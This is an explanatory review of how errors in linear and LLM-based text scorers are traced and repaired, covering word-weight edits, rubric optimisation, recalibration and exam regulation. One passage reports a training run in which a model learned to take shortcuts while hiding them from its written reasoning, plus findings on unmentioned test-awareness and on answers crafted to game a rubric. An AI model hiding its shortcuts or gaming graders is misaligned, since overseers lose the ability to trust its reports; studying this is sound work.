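The last row of the table is evidence against relying on word edits. During the experiment, the model used only ten automatically chosen words unless people added more. When Kulesza and colleagues later refitted the classifiers with every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group's classifiers were better. That group had almost four times as many labels, which more than made up for not knowing why the model erred. Where labels are easy to collect, gathering more of them may be a better use of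 half an hour than editing weights.

In an earlier experiment, people could see the side effects of each edit as they made it. In *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011), 22 students worked in pairs on a program that sorted emails into five folders. They could drag a bar to change the importance of any of about 6,000 words. The program immediately recalculated its prediction for every message in the inbox and marked the changed predictions in red.

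Even so, the pairs ran into an average of 29 difficulties in 40 minutes. Of these difficulties, 40% were in choosing which word or message to work on, and 28% were in following how a change had affected the other predictions. Sixteen of the 22 students wrote that they had trouble telling which words mattered.

The help-desk example avoids this problem because one large contribution is plainly wrong. If 30 words each add 0.05 to a score that is 1.0 too high, the error is just as traceable, but removing one word lowers the score by only 0.05. Removing 20 of them would correct the score, but someone would then have to consider the side effects of each removal.

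*Why Should I Trust You?*, the 2016 paper whose atheism classifier relied on words such as "Posting", also reports an experiment in which crowdworkers helped improve a classifier. As Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe it, the workers saw the important words for ten predictions and marked those that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted the marked words from the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process for three rounds. The classifier generalised better after every round, so even if other words gained some of the deleted weight, this did not cancel the benefit. The importance of each word was only an estimate, so a rough explanation can be enough to repair an obvious fault.

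### Switching off features in a neural network

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, tried a similar repair on small neural networks. Each network turned a text into 30 learned features, and its last layer, a linear model, weighted them. The features had no names, so the researchers illustrated each one with a cloud of the phrases that activated it most. Ten crowdworkers said which class each cloud suggested. If the majority's answer did not match the class the feature supported, the researchers disabled the feature. They then refitted the last layer on the original data.

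In a preliminary test, disabling the ten features that crowdworkers had rated worst slightly raised macro-F1 on restaurant reviews but slightly lowered it on product reviews. So some features that looked useless to people were still helping the model.

A second test used posts about Christianity and atheism from 20 Newsgroups. Based on the crowdworkers' answers, the researchers disabled about 14 of the 30 features, many of which had picked up people's names. Macro-F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on other posts from the same collection but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on religious web pages. A developer who checked only the held-out posts would have concluded that the repair did harm, so repairs to spurious features need to be tested on texts from another source.

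The results on gender bias were mixed. One set of networks classified people as surgeons or nurses from short biographies. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues measured how far the error rates for men and women differed from the overall rates. Disabling about 11 features reduced this difference from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives.

On abusive language, however, disabling 12 features increased the gender bias. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. When one annotator disabled every feature involving gender words, 18 on average, the bias fell on nearly all measures, but macro-F1 dropped by 4% on one collection and 1% on another.

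Proxies could explain the increase. Once some features were gone, refitting may have put more weight on the remaining features that mixed gender with abuse, just as "weekend" took over from "Monday". The researchers did not report the weights before and after, so this is only a possibility. The case also shows that a learned feature can combine a useful pattern with a harmful one, so switching it off removes both.

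### Small models with obvious faults

Most of this research concerns small models with faults that are easy to see. Of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed, ten used naive Bayes, logistic regression or a support vector machine, and only two used pretrained language models. Five used the 20 Newsgroups dataset. Four simulated the feedback instead of collecting it from people.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni repeat a criticism that such tests are often too easy, because simple preprocessing, such as deleting names and punctuation, would have removed the faults. They also report that feedback improves a model only slightly when it is already reasonably good. People tend to correct the few features that surprise them most, and non-experts are poor at judging how large a weight should be. The "Monday" example is similarly easy, since anyone can see that the word is irrelevant and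 its weight should be 0.

A series of sensible fixes can make a model worse overall, because developers judge each one only by the example that prompted it. Checking every label that each fix changes reduces this risk.

### Fixing the inspected texts and little else

A recent study tested repairs on a more demanding task, grading search results. Search engine developers often ask an LLM to grade how relevant each result is to a query. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) instead had Claude Opus 5.5 write three short Python programs for each query. Each program looks for words and patterns in a text to answer set questions, such as whether the text is on the subject and whether it contains an exact answer. A fixed formula turns each program's answers into a grade, and the final grade is the average of the three, rounded down. Writing the programs costs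 between $0.17 and $0.49 per query, and no LLM is involved after that.

Errors in these programs are traceable, although the programs are not linear models, because their rules can combine words in any way. The table compares the programs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a judge, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two sets of grades are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance. Both are compared against grades from trained assessors at NIST, the American standards agency. The last two columns show results when the LLM writing the programs and the LLM judge each saw 16 graded texts for the query.

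| Collection | Programs | LLM judge | Programs, 16 examples | LLM judge, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages, 2019 | 0.613 | 0.559 | 0.756 | 0.626 |
| Web passages, 2020 | 0.483 | 0.496 | 0.649 | 0.531 |
| Web passages, 2021 | 0.653 | 0.635 | 0.750 | 0.713 |
| Web passages, 2022 | 0.549 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.591 |
| Web passages, 2023 | 0.490 | 0.538 | 0.607 | 0.604 |
| Robust04 (long documents) | 0.392 | 0.482 | 0.424 | 0.473 |
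| Covid-19 research | 0.508 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.678 |

The programs did about as well as the LLM judge on most of the web passages and worse on the longer documents. One of their errors was on the query "what is cold bridging". A relevant passage told readers to think of anything in a wall that isn't insulation as a bridge for heat and cold. Every program searched for a phrase such as "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge", found none and gave the passage the lowest grade. The cause is clear, and the obvious repair is to add more phrases to the list.

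Repairs of this kind barely helped. Agichtein and colleagues showed the LLM the errors that its programs had made on the 16 graded passages and had it revise the code. Errors on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%. On other passages, alpha changed by +0.002, −0.005 and +0.006 in the three years tested. Three other kinds of correction did no better:

- Revising the shared code that turns answers into grades changed alpha by between −0.014 and +0.003.
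- Revising the guidance in the LLM's own prompt lowered it by 0.010.
- Adding written guidelines based on ten graded queries lowered it by 0.017 in one year and 0.037 in another.

Agichtein and colleagues suggest that corrections fitted to a few errors do not generalise, and the error rates support this. An error rate of 9–12% on 16 passages is only one or two errors per query. The LLM had also seen those 16 grades when it first wrote the programs, so the remaining errors were probably unusual. Adding a phrase for "cold bridging" helps only with passages that contain that phrase.

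The 16 examples helped much more when the LLM received them before writing the programs, raising alpha by 0.096 to 0.166. Without them, the programs for 2019 and 2020 gave the lowest grade to more than a quarter of the passages that assessors had graded highest. With them, the share was below 9%. Four queries in each year accounted for at least 90% of the errors made without the examples. A fault that causes many errors on one query is worth finding, but each of the errors that remained may have had its own cause.

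In a linear model, changing the weight of a word that occurs in 0.1% of texts can alter at most 0.1% of the labels, for better or worse. Correcting a rare word's weight therefore carries little risk but also fixes few errors. Before editing a weight, it is worth counting how often the feature occurs and checking whether it caused the error.

The experiment provides less evidence about repairs by people, because an LLM made all the revisions. A builder might have thought of more ways to describe cold bridging. Agichtein and colleagues did not test how well people can read and check the programs.

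### Overlooking errors in a visible model

Tracing an error is only useful once someone has noticed it, and showing people how a model works can make them less likely to notice its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Everyone in an experiment saw the same flats and predictions, but only some saw the model's weights.

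People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The last two flats in the first experiment unusually had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the weights corrected these prices less than people who could not.

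Information overload seems to be the reason. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note that the flats were unusual, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. People who saw the weights also did better in the third experiment, in which everyone made their own estimate before seeing the model.

The participants were members of the public estimating flat prices, so the size of the effect may be different for developers repairing a text scorer. But a table of contributions beside each essay could distract a marker in the same way. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues show that the order matters, which suggests that markers should judge the essay first and open the table only when they disagree with the score.

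### When a weight looks wrong but isn't

A large weight on an irrelevant word is not always a fault. Researchers who use linear models to interpret brain recordings know this problem well. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, give strong correlation between inputs as one reason that linear weights are hard to interpret. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* adds that a model often gives weight to a brain region with no relevant signal because this cancels noise in another region.

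Another brain-imaging paper, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, gives an example in which one measurement equals the quantity of interest minus some noise, and a second measurement is that noise alone. Adding the two measurements predicts the quantity perfectly, so each has a weight of 1, even though the noise is unrelated to the quantity.

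The same can happen with words. Suppose many emails to the help desk end with a standard footer containing the words "urgent" and "disclaimer". A model that counts words might learn a weight of +1 for "urgent" and −1 for "disclaimer", so the footer adds nothing to the score. Someone investigating a missed message could see −1 beside "disclaimer", decide that the word has nothing to do with urgency and set its weight to 0. Every email with the footer would then gain a point, and many would become false alarms.

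Brain researchers often deal with this by using the Haufe transformation, which replaces each weight with a measure based on how the feature varies with the model's output. For the noise in the example, this measure is close to zero, which correctly shows that the noise is unrelated to the quantity of interest. But the measure would be a poor guide to repair, because it would make "disclaimer" look harmless to delete. The original weight correctly shows that deleting the word would raise the score of every email with the footer by one point. The advance list of side effects would be full of those emails, so anyone who checked it would see the mistake before making it.

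## How can the errors of a large language model scorer be explained and fixed?

Developers look for the cause of an LLM scorer's error in the reasons the model writes, in how its score responds to changes in the text, or in its internal activity. To fix the error, they can adjust the scores, rewrite the rubric, add marked examples or train the model further, and some of these repairs work even when the cause is unknown.

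### What the written reasons can show

The model's own explanation of its score is the easiest evidence to get. If it lists a step as missing when the student wrote that step down, a teacher can see that the model misread the answer. If it describes a serious mistake but the model takes off few marks, as Gemini 3 Pro did with the trigonometry problem, the model found the mistake but did not penalize it enough.

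The reasons an LLM gives for a score don't prove what caused it. An LLM generates text in order, so only reasons written before the score can influence it. A developer can test whether they did by editing them and letting the model continue. If changing "a major error" to "a minor slip" doesn't change the score, the score probably did not depend on that remark.

Training can make what a model writes a less reliable guide to what it does. Google found an example during safety work on its Gemini 4 Argon model, which Dragan and Popa (2026) present in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer, while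 signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

Even at the end of that run, the model mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still informative. But a developer who trains an essay scorer until its reasons sound faithful to the rubric may improve the reasons without improving the scoring. Leaving the reasoning out of the penalty may not be enough. In the toy tasks of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, penalising models for mentioning a form of cheating in their final answers also removed mentions of it from their reasoning.

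Newer models may also write down less of what they compute. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Scoring an essay requires even less writing, since the model can reply with a single digit. A model's rationale is therefore best treated as a guess about what caused the score, which someone can test by changing the essay.

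### Changing the text and scoring it again

Suppose an essay gets a 3, and the rationale blames an irrelevant anecdote. If deleting the anecdote raises the score to 4, the anecdote lowered this essay's score, whatever the rationale said. Several things can spoil the test:

- The model may give the same essay different scores on different runs, so the developer should score both versions several times.
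- Deleting the anecdote also shortens the essay. Replacing it with a relevant passage of the same length separates the two effects.
- Whole-number scores hide small changes. If the model's probabilities are available, their average is more sensitive. A 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 4 average to 3.4.

Interactions between passages are harder to deal with. If an essay has two irrelevant anecdotes and the model gives at most a 3 to any essay that strays off topic, deleting only one doesn't change the score, but deleting both might raise it to 5. Someone who tested one passage at a time would conclude that neither mattered. A 20-sentence essay has 20 single deletions, 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, so testing them all is impractical.

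A developer can also change the material given to the model alongside the text it scores. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe an AI assistant that retrieved three passages about building costs, then told a user that they did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. An LLM judge given only this answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When also given the passages, the judge flagged that one of them gave a price range.

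Kumar and colleagues tested three judges with and without the source, on a collection of texts checked against sources. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faulty and faultless items, was 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. The judges' prices differed by a factor of at least ten, but using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing source. This kind of test traces the fault to the set-up, where it is easy to repair, but does not explain the model's internal workings.

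Acting on comments from a judge that lacks the necessary information can make answers worse. In one experiment, a model revised its answers using comments from a judge that had not seen the task, and the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Simply telling the model to revise raised the share to 87%.

### Looking inside the model

Each layer of an LLM turns a text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for information about a score in these numbers and then alter them to see whether the score changes. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) did both in *Inside the Scorer*, using 25 open-weight base models, which are LLMs not further trained to follow instructions. The models scored 75 responses from BESTEP, a test of academic English for college students in Taiwan.

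Huang and colleagues first trained a linear model to predict the human scores from the activations. At each LLM's best layer, this model explained an average of 77% of the variation in scores for the longest task and 43% for the shortest. The activations therefore contain information about quality, but the LLM may not use that information when it gives a score.

Another LLM then worsened 26 good responses on one criterion at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. Two trained raters correctly identified the criterion in every worsened response. The average difference in activations between the good and worsened versions gave a "direction" for each criterion. On the two longer tasks, the directions for different criteria were partly distinct.

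The last step was steering, which means adding a direction to the LLM's activations while it scored a worsened essay. Five of the six directions raised the score, by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average. But the direction that matched the damage raised it by an average of only 0.0074 points more than the others, or about 2% of the effect. For example, adding the grammar direction to an essay with bad grammar was little better than adding the vocabulary direction. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have one shared control over the score rather than a separate one for each criterion.

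The study found no advantage in matching the repair to the damaged criterion. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the LLM doesn't keep its criteria separate, because the study measured only the overall score. Suppose a linear scorer adds a grammar score to a vocabulary score. If bad grammar lowers the total by one point, adding a point to either score restores it. Repairing grammar then works no better than repairing vocabulary, even though the scorer keeps the two completely separate. A better test would ask the LLM for separate grammar and vocabulary scores and check which of them each direction changes.

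In one of the study's control experiments, which supports the conclusion more directly, Huang and colleagues removed from each direction the part that all the criteria share. What remained no longer raised the score, so most of the effect came from something like a general signal of quality. When they removed only the overlap between two criteria, the two remainders still raised the score, by about the same amount.

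The base models were also poor scorers, with a median correlation of 0.41 with the human scores, and none had more than about 10 billion parameters. The seven that agreed best with the human scores showed the same pattern. Human raters also let an overall impression affect their scores for separate criteria (the halo effect), and the models may have learned this from people. Whether or not they did, an exam provider should not assume that a low "grammar" score from an LLM reflects grammar alone.

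A newer method translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one LLM to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both were trained to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its written output did not mention this.

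The descriptions can also reveal what a model has inferred about a user, such as an occupation. This could help test the idea that LLMs mark learners of English harshly because they assume a native speaker wrote the essay. But the training does not directly reward true descriptions, and even a true description would not show that the assumption changed the score. Checking that would require telling the model that the writer is learning English and scoring the essay again.

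Researchers do not expect these methods to produce a full table of contributions soon. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can be useful within 18 months. Translating activations into text has proved easier, and Anthropic now uses such tools to monitor its models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar shift by Google DeepMind's team.

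### Recalibrating the scores

The simplest fix is to adjust the model's scores afterwards, without changing the model. Suppose a teacher and an LLM have each scored the same five essays from 1 to 5.

| Essay | Teacher | LLM | Error | LLM + 1 | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | +1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 3 | −2 | 4 | −1 |

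The LLM's scores are one point too low on average, so the correction adds 1 to every score. This raises the number of exact matches from one to three and QWK from 0.48 to 0.76. The ranking of the essays doesn't change. The correction also makes the score for Essay C, which was originally correct, one point too high.

In practice, the teacher needs more than five essays to estimate the offset, and a separate set to check the result. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the teacher can estimate the offset to within about 0.3 points from 25 marked essays and to within about 0.16 from 100. A formula converts the old scores into the new ones, so anyone can list every change in advance without running the LLM again, and needs human scores only to tell which changes are improvements.

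Crowded scores require stretching as well as shifting, and this involves a trade-off. Suppose an LLM's scores have the right average but only half the human spread, and correlate with the human scores at 0.6. The formula for QWK given earlier leads to these results, with the human variance set to 1:

| Adjustment | Spread compared with human | Mean squared error | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
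| Stretch for the smallest squared error | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Stretch to the human spread | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Adjusting the LLM's scores to match the spread of human scores raises QWK and lets more students reach the top grades, but it also magnifies the LLM's mistakes. No adjustment of this kind improves the correlation with human scores. When a scorer is only moderately good at telling essays apart, keeping its scores near the middle nearly minimizes squared error.

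A correction also applies only to the set-up it was developed for. GPT-5.1 Instant marked essays too harshly when Kay and colleagues submitted them one at a time, and too generously when they submitted them all in one conversation. Raising its scores to correct the harsh marking would have made the generous marking worse.

### Rewriting the rubric

Recalibration gives essays with the same original score the same new score, but changing the rubric can affect their scores differently. Written criteria don't always help an LLM, however. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring*, tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on ten short-answer exam questions. On four of them, the model agreed less well with human raters with the experts' rubric than without one. The largest fall in QWK was from 0.40 to 0.32, and the smallest was 0.001. Wang and colleagues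 suggest that phrases such as "partially correct" rely on human judgement that the model applies inconsistently.

They therefore had LLMs learn general instructions for writing rubrics, called a skill. The small model uses the current instructions to write a rubric, then scores about 100 student answers and gives a short reason for each score. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, compares these with the human scores, looks for common causes of error and revises the instructions. It is not allowed to mention the subject of the question in them. The small model then writes a new rubric and scores a separate set of answers. The revision is kept only if QWK improves on that set, and the process stops after three revisions in a row fail to improve it.

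This procedure uses rationales well. They help the stronger model decide what to change, but they need not identify the true cause of the errors, because the procedure tests the change on separate answers.

The method started from three different sets of instructions for each of the ten questions and produced 30 skills, 27 of which did better than the instructions they started from. The median improvement in QWK was 31%. Some of this improvement only made up for poor starting rubrics. Before the revisions, 11 of the 30 rubrics did better than no rubric, and afterwards 24 did. The method also needs a lot of labelled data. Each question had 1,300 to 1,800 scored answers, and 80% of them were available for revising and selecting the instructions. A linear model trained on the same answers would have been a useful comparison.

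In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) treat a rubric as the specification of a measurement, so the same LLM with two different rubrics is in effect two measuring instruments. They check that each criterion is clear and covers one thing, that different LLMs agree when they apply it, that the scores match human preferences, and that a bad answer cannot easily earn a high score. For example, an LLM using a rubric that asks for "helpful and factual" answers might give a high score to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return period when the shop's policy is 30 days.

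Researchers tested two repairs on pairs of AI answers for which people had chosen the better one. The first kept only the criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. This raised the LLM judge's agreement with people from 65.0% to 68.6% of pairs.

The second repair was to rewrite criteria that were easy to exploit, for instance by capping the score of answers with a certain fault. To test the criteria, one LLM wrote answers designed to score well while violating a criterion, and another checked that they did violate it. After the rewriting, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, with little loss of agreement between judges. A rival method called Auto-Rubric did slightly better on human preferences (68.7%) and better against attacks, 30% of which succeeded.

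### Predicting what an edit will do

Wang and colleagues accept or reject each revision on QWK alone, which can hide side effects. A gain might come from ten corrections, or from 50 corrections and 40 new errors. *RUBRICWORLD* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts corrections and new errors separately at each boundary between neighbouring scores. If graders have put 20 answers on the wrong side of the boundary between 3 and 4 and 80 on the right side, an edit that corrects six of the 20 has a correction rate of 30%. If it also misplaces two of the 80, its degradation rate is 2.5%.

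Each round of RubricWorld works as follows:

1. The LLM scorer grades a set of answers that people have already scored. The program groups the errors by boundary and direction, such as answers that deserve a 3 but got a 4, and chooses one group to work on.
2. An LLM proposes five small edits to the rubric, each of which tightens, loosens or clarifies that distinction.
3. A separate model predicts every edit's correction and degradation rates at every boundary. It bases the predictions on the wording of the edit, the current rubric and the measured effects of earlier edits.
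4. The program selects the edit with the highest predicted correction rate among those whose predicted degradation is acceptable.
5. The scorer grades the answers again with this edit in place. The measured effects become training data for the prediction model, even if the program later rejects the edit.
6. The scorer applies the old and new rubrics to fresh held-out answers. The program keeps the edit only if it can be confident that the correction rate is at least 80% and the degradation rate at most 8%.

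Pu and colleagues compared RubricWorld with other prompting methods on three sets of exam answers, using three LLM scorers and three measures. RubricWorld had the best result in 20 of the 27 comparisons. The largest gains were on ASAP 2.0, the essays by American school students. The table gives the QWK after five rounds.

| Scorer | Original rubric | Best rival method | RubricWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
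| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 18.2% to 46.7%. The gain is large partly because the starting accuracy was barely above the 16.7% expected from choosing one of the six scores at random. Kucia and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B reached a QWK of 0.53 on ASAP 2.0 with a short prompt and no optimisation, though perhaps on different essays. Pu and colleagues did not test whether recalibrating the original scores would have achieved some of the same gain. On a set of short answers where GPT-5 mini already did well, a rival method, GradeOpt, was slightly better than RubricWorld.

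The results are also hard to reconcile with the acceptance rule, which requires an edit to correct at least 80% of the errors it targets. The selected edits corrected only 16.2% on average, so at most about one in five could have met the requirement.

The effects of an edit to a rubric are hard to foresee because they can depend on the version being edited. In one example, Pu and colleagues applied the same edit to two versions of a rubric that had similar accuracy. With the first version, the edit corrected 41 scores and made 10 correct scores wrong, raising accuracy from 27.4% to 33.6%. With the second, it corrected 7 and made 23 wrong, lowering accuracy from 28.6% to 25.4%. In a linear model, by contrast, a given change to a weight shifts the same scores by the same amount, regardless of earlier changes to other weights.

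Taking the current rubric into account improves the prediction model's predictions, but they are still rough. On rubrics the model had not seen, its predicted correction rates were off by an average of 25 percentage points and its predicted degradation rates by 20. The predictions can help choose between candidates, but the final decision still has to be based on held-out answers. When the program accepted edits based on the predictions alone, the degradation rate was 14.2%. Adding the held-out test reduced it to 3.2% and raised QWK.

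### Marked examples and fine-tuning

Adding marked examples to the prompt needs the least labelled data of any repair that changes what the model does, since a handful may be enough, but the results are erratic. In experiments by Pu and colleagues, examples lowered the accuracy of all three scorers on ASAP 2.0. On ASAP-SAS, a set of short answers, examples raised the accuracy of all three but lowered their QWK, so the scorers gave the right score more often but ordered the answers less well.

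Agichtein and colleagues saw more consistent gains on web passages when the examples came from the same query. Such examples probably show more specifically what the assessors wanted. Examples can also mislead a model if, for instance, all the high-scoring ones are long. The developer therefore needs other marked texts to check whether a particular set of examples helps.

Fine-tuning suits errors caused by unwritten scoring conventions, and may also be the best way to fix errors that persist when the instructions are already clear. It generally needs hundreds or thousands of marked texts. Because it changes the parameters that the model uses for every text, it can alter any score, so the developer has to compare the old and new models on held-out texts, including some from other exams or sources. The developer should also check the model's reasons again, since training on scores can change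 how well the reasons reflect the scoring.

### Calculated and measured side effects

Developers can calculate the side effects of editing a linear model's weights, but they have to run the LLM to measure those of a prompt edit. For example, they can score 20,000 archived messages with both the old and new prompts, then read the ones whose labels changed. They need human labels only to judge which changes are improvements. But the LLM has to score every message again, and some labels may change just because its answers vary between runs. Scoring the messages twice with the old prompt shows roughly how many.

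The greater difference is in what the developer can know about future texts. After correcting the weight on "Monday", the developer knows that the correction cannot change the label of any future message without that word. After changing a prompt, the developer can only estimate from tests how often labels will change. If the new prompt makes no errors on 36 randomly chosen texts that the old one scored correctly, the developer can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than 8% of such texts wrong. To be equally confident that it gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong, the developer needs about 3,000 such texts with no errors.

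However, a prompt edit can do far more than a weight edit, because it can state a rule that weights on words and word pairs could only approximate. The help desk could tell an LLM that a message is urgent only if something the sender needs has stopped working or become too slow to use. This rule covers "Monday, servers slow" and a message saying that a page takes five minutes to load, but excludes "No rush, take it slow". If adding the rule corrects 200 errors and causes five, it may well be the better repair, even though nobody could have listed the five in advance.

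Kumar and colleagues found evidence that plain instructions can have large effects. When they varied four kinds of information given to a judge, stating the requirements reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per faultless answer. The judge had lacked information it needed. Instructions have had less effect when a model already had the relevant rule, as with Gemini 3 Pro's mathematics marking and the crowded marks in OpRaise's trials.

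## What do practitioners give up when they choose the opaque scorer?

An organisation that replaces a linear text model with an LLM scorer may no longer be able to reproduce a score exactly. It also needs more evidence to defend its scores, and it can tell people less when they ask for reasons. How much it loses in each case depends on how it runs the LLM and how much it disclosed about the old scorer.

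### Getting the same score twice

A linear model always gives the same score for the same feature values, so anyone who has kept the weights and the program that measures the features can recompute a disputed score years later.

An LLM chooses each piece of its reply from many possible continuations, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely continuation. Casabianca and colleagues found that at this setting a fine-tuned Llama model repeated its scores perfectly, but GPT-4 did not. One likely cause is rounding. A provider's computers process many customers' requests together, which can create tiny numerical differences that change which one the model picks when two continuations are almost equally likely.

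Even rare changes matter in a large exam. If 1% of pass–fail results changed between runs, 1,000 of 100,000 candidates would get a different result on another run. Scoring every essay five times and taking the most common result would make such changes rarer but cost five times as much.

Withdrawal of a model is harder to work around. Companies that offer LLMs over the internet set dates for retiring old versions, and their customers have no control over those dates. Once a version is retired, an exam board can't rerun the scorer for an appeal or check whether it treated some group unfairly. The next exam needs a new model, which may score more harshly or more generously. Casabianca and colleagues therefore consider such services unsuitable for keeping scores consistent over the long term.

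An exam board that uses a large language model scorer should have it score the same set of responses in every exam period, as testing bodies already do with human raters. The board can then correct for the average shift between model versions, but some essays will still score higher or lower than they would have the year before.

Running an open-weight model on the board's own computers avoids most of this. The board can keep the exact model version, prompt, settings and software, and the Llama result shows that such a model can reproduce its scores. The board may lose some accuracy, since the strongest LLMs are usually available only as hosted services.

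### A heavier burden of proof

A testing body should be able to show that its scores measure what the exam claims to measure. Casabianca and colleagues list the evidence needed to show this for human raters and for several kinds of automated scorer. Some of the evidence is the same for all scorers. For example, scores should relate sensibly to the rest of the exam, and the testing body should study how they affect candidates. The table gives the main differences between a scorer with hand-built features, such as e-rater, and a generative scorer, an LLM that writes out a score.

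| What the testing body must show | Hand-built features | Generative scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores follow the rubric | A documented link between features and rubric, and expert review of the features and weights | Records of prompts, examples and fine-tuning, and expert review of the model's written reasons |
| Scores are repeatable | No separate study | Repeated scoring over time, and an account of how variation affects reliability |
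| Scores agree with people | Comparison with human ratings before and during use | The same, given enough human ratings |
| Scores are fair to different groups | Comparisons by group, including how each feature works in each group | Comparisons by group, estimates of which words influenced scores, and reports on the LLM's training data and known biases |

The generative scorer needs more kinds of evidence partly because the most direct checks are impossible. Experts can read e-rater's weights, object that one feature counts for too much, and test whether a feature puts speakers of one language at a disadvantage. An LLM has no named features to check, so the testing body has to rely on the model's written reasons and on estimates of word importance, neither of which reliably explains the score. A customer of a commercial LLM may also be unable to find out what data the company trained it on.

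Casabianca and colleagues filled in the list for their own trial of GPT-4 and found many gaps. They had not scored the essays at different times, compared the scores with other parts of the exams, asked experts to annotate answers at each score level or analysed how GPT-4 handled off-topic answers. They also had too few essays to compare groups of candidates. They judged the evidence too weak to report GPT-4's scores without e-rater or human ratings alongside.

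The additional requirements are reasonable, although ETS built e-rater and so has an interest in setting a high standard for rivals. Repeated scoring, for example, is required because an LLM's scores can change. Some of the gaps also reflect the trial's small size, since comparing groups takes a large sample with any scorer.

Gathering the extra evidence also reduces the savings. Anyone with basic programming skills can write a scoring prompt, but reviewing hundreds of answers takes experts' time. An exam board with a million candidates can spread that cost, but a university department with 200 essays might spend less by marking them by hand.

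### Reasons owed to the person scored

In the European Union, a person's right to an explanation depends mainly on what the score is used for. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions that an organisation bases on certain "high-risk" AI systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*).

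The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain the list of high-risk uses, which includes systems for evaluating learning outcomes. Euronews (2025) gives evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples.

It is unclear whether a student could enforce this right today. Article 86 took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Article 86 unchanged but postponed the rules that classify and regulate these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is therefore in force before the rules that determine which systems it covers.

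Systems already in use before December 2027 come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. If replacing a withdrawn LLM counts as a significant change, an exam board that replaces one to keep an old system running could bring that system under the Act.

A linear scorer isn't exempt from these rules just because it isn't generative. The 2026 regulation lists the kinds of AI system that official assessors can be approved to examine, and it lists machine learning that processes text separately from generative AI.

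Article 86 also requires less than a full table of contributions. An exam board with a linear scorer could tell a student that the logarithm of the number of discourse units lowered the score by 0.3, which is exact but not very clear. An LLM could write a much clearer explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached the score. It may be safest to have an examiner mark the essay again and explain the new mark, though this explains the examiner's judgement and not the original score.

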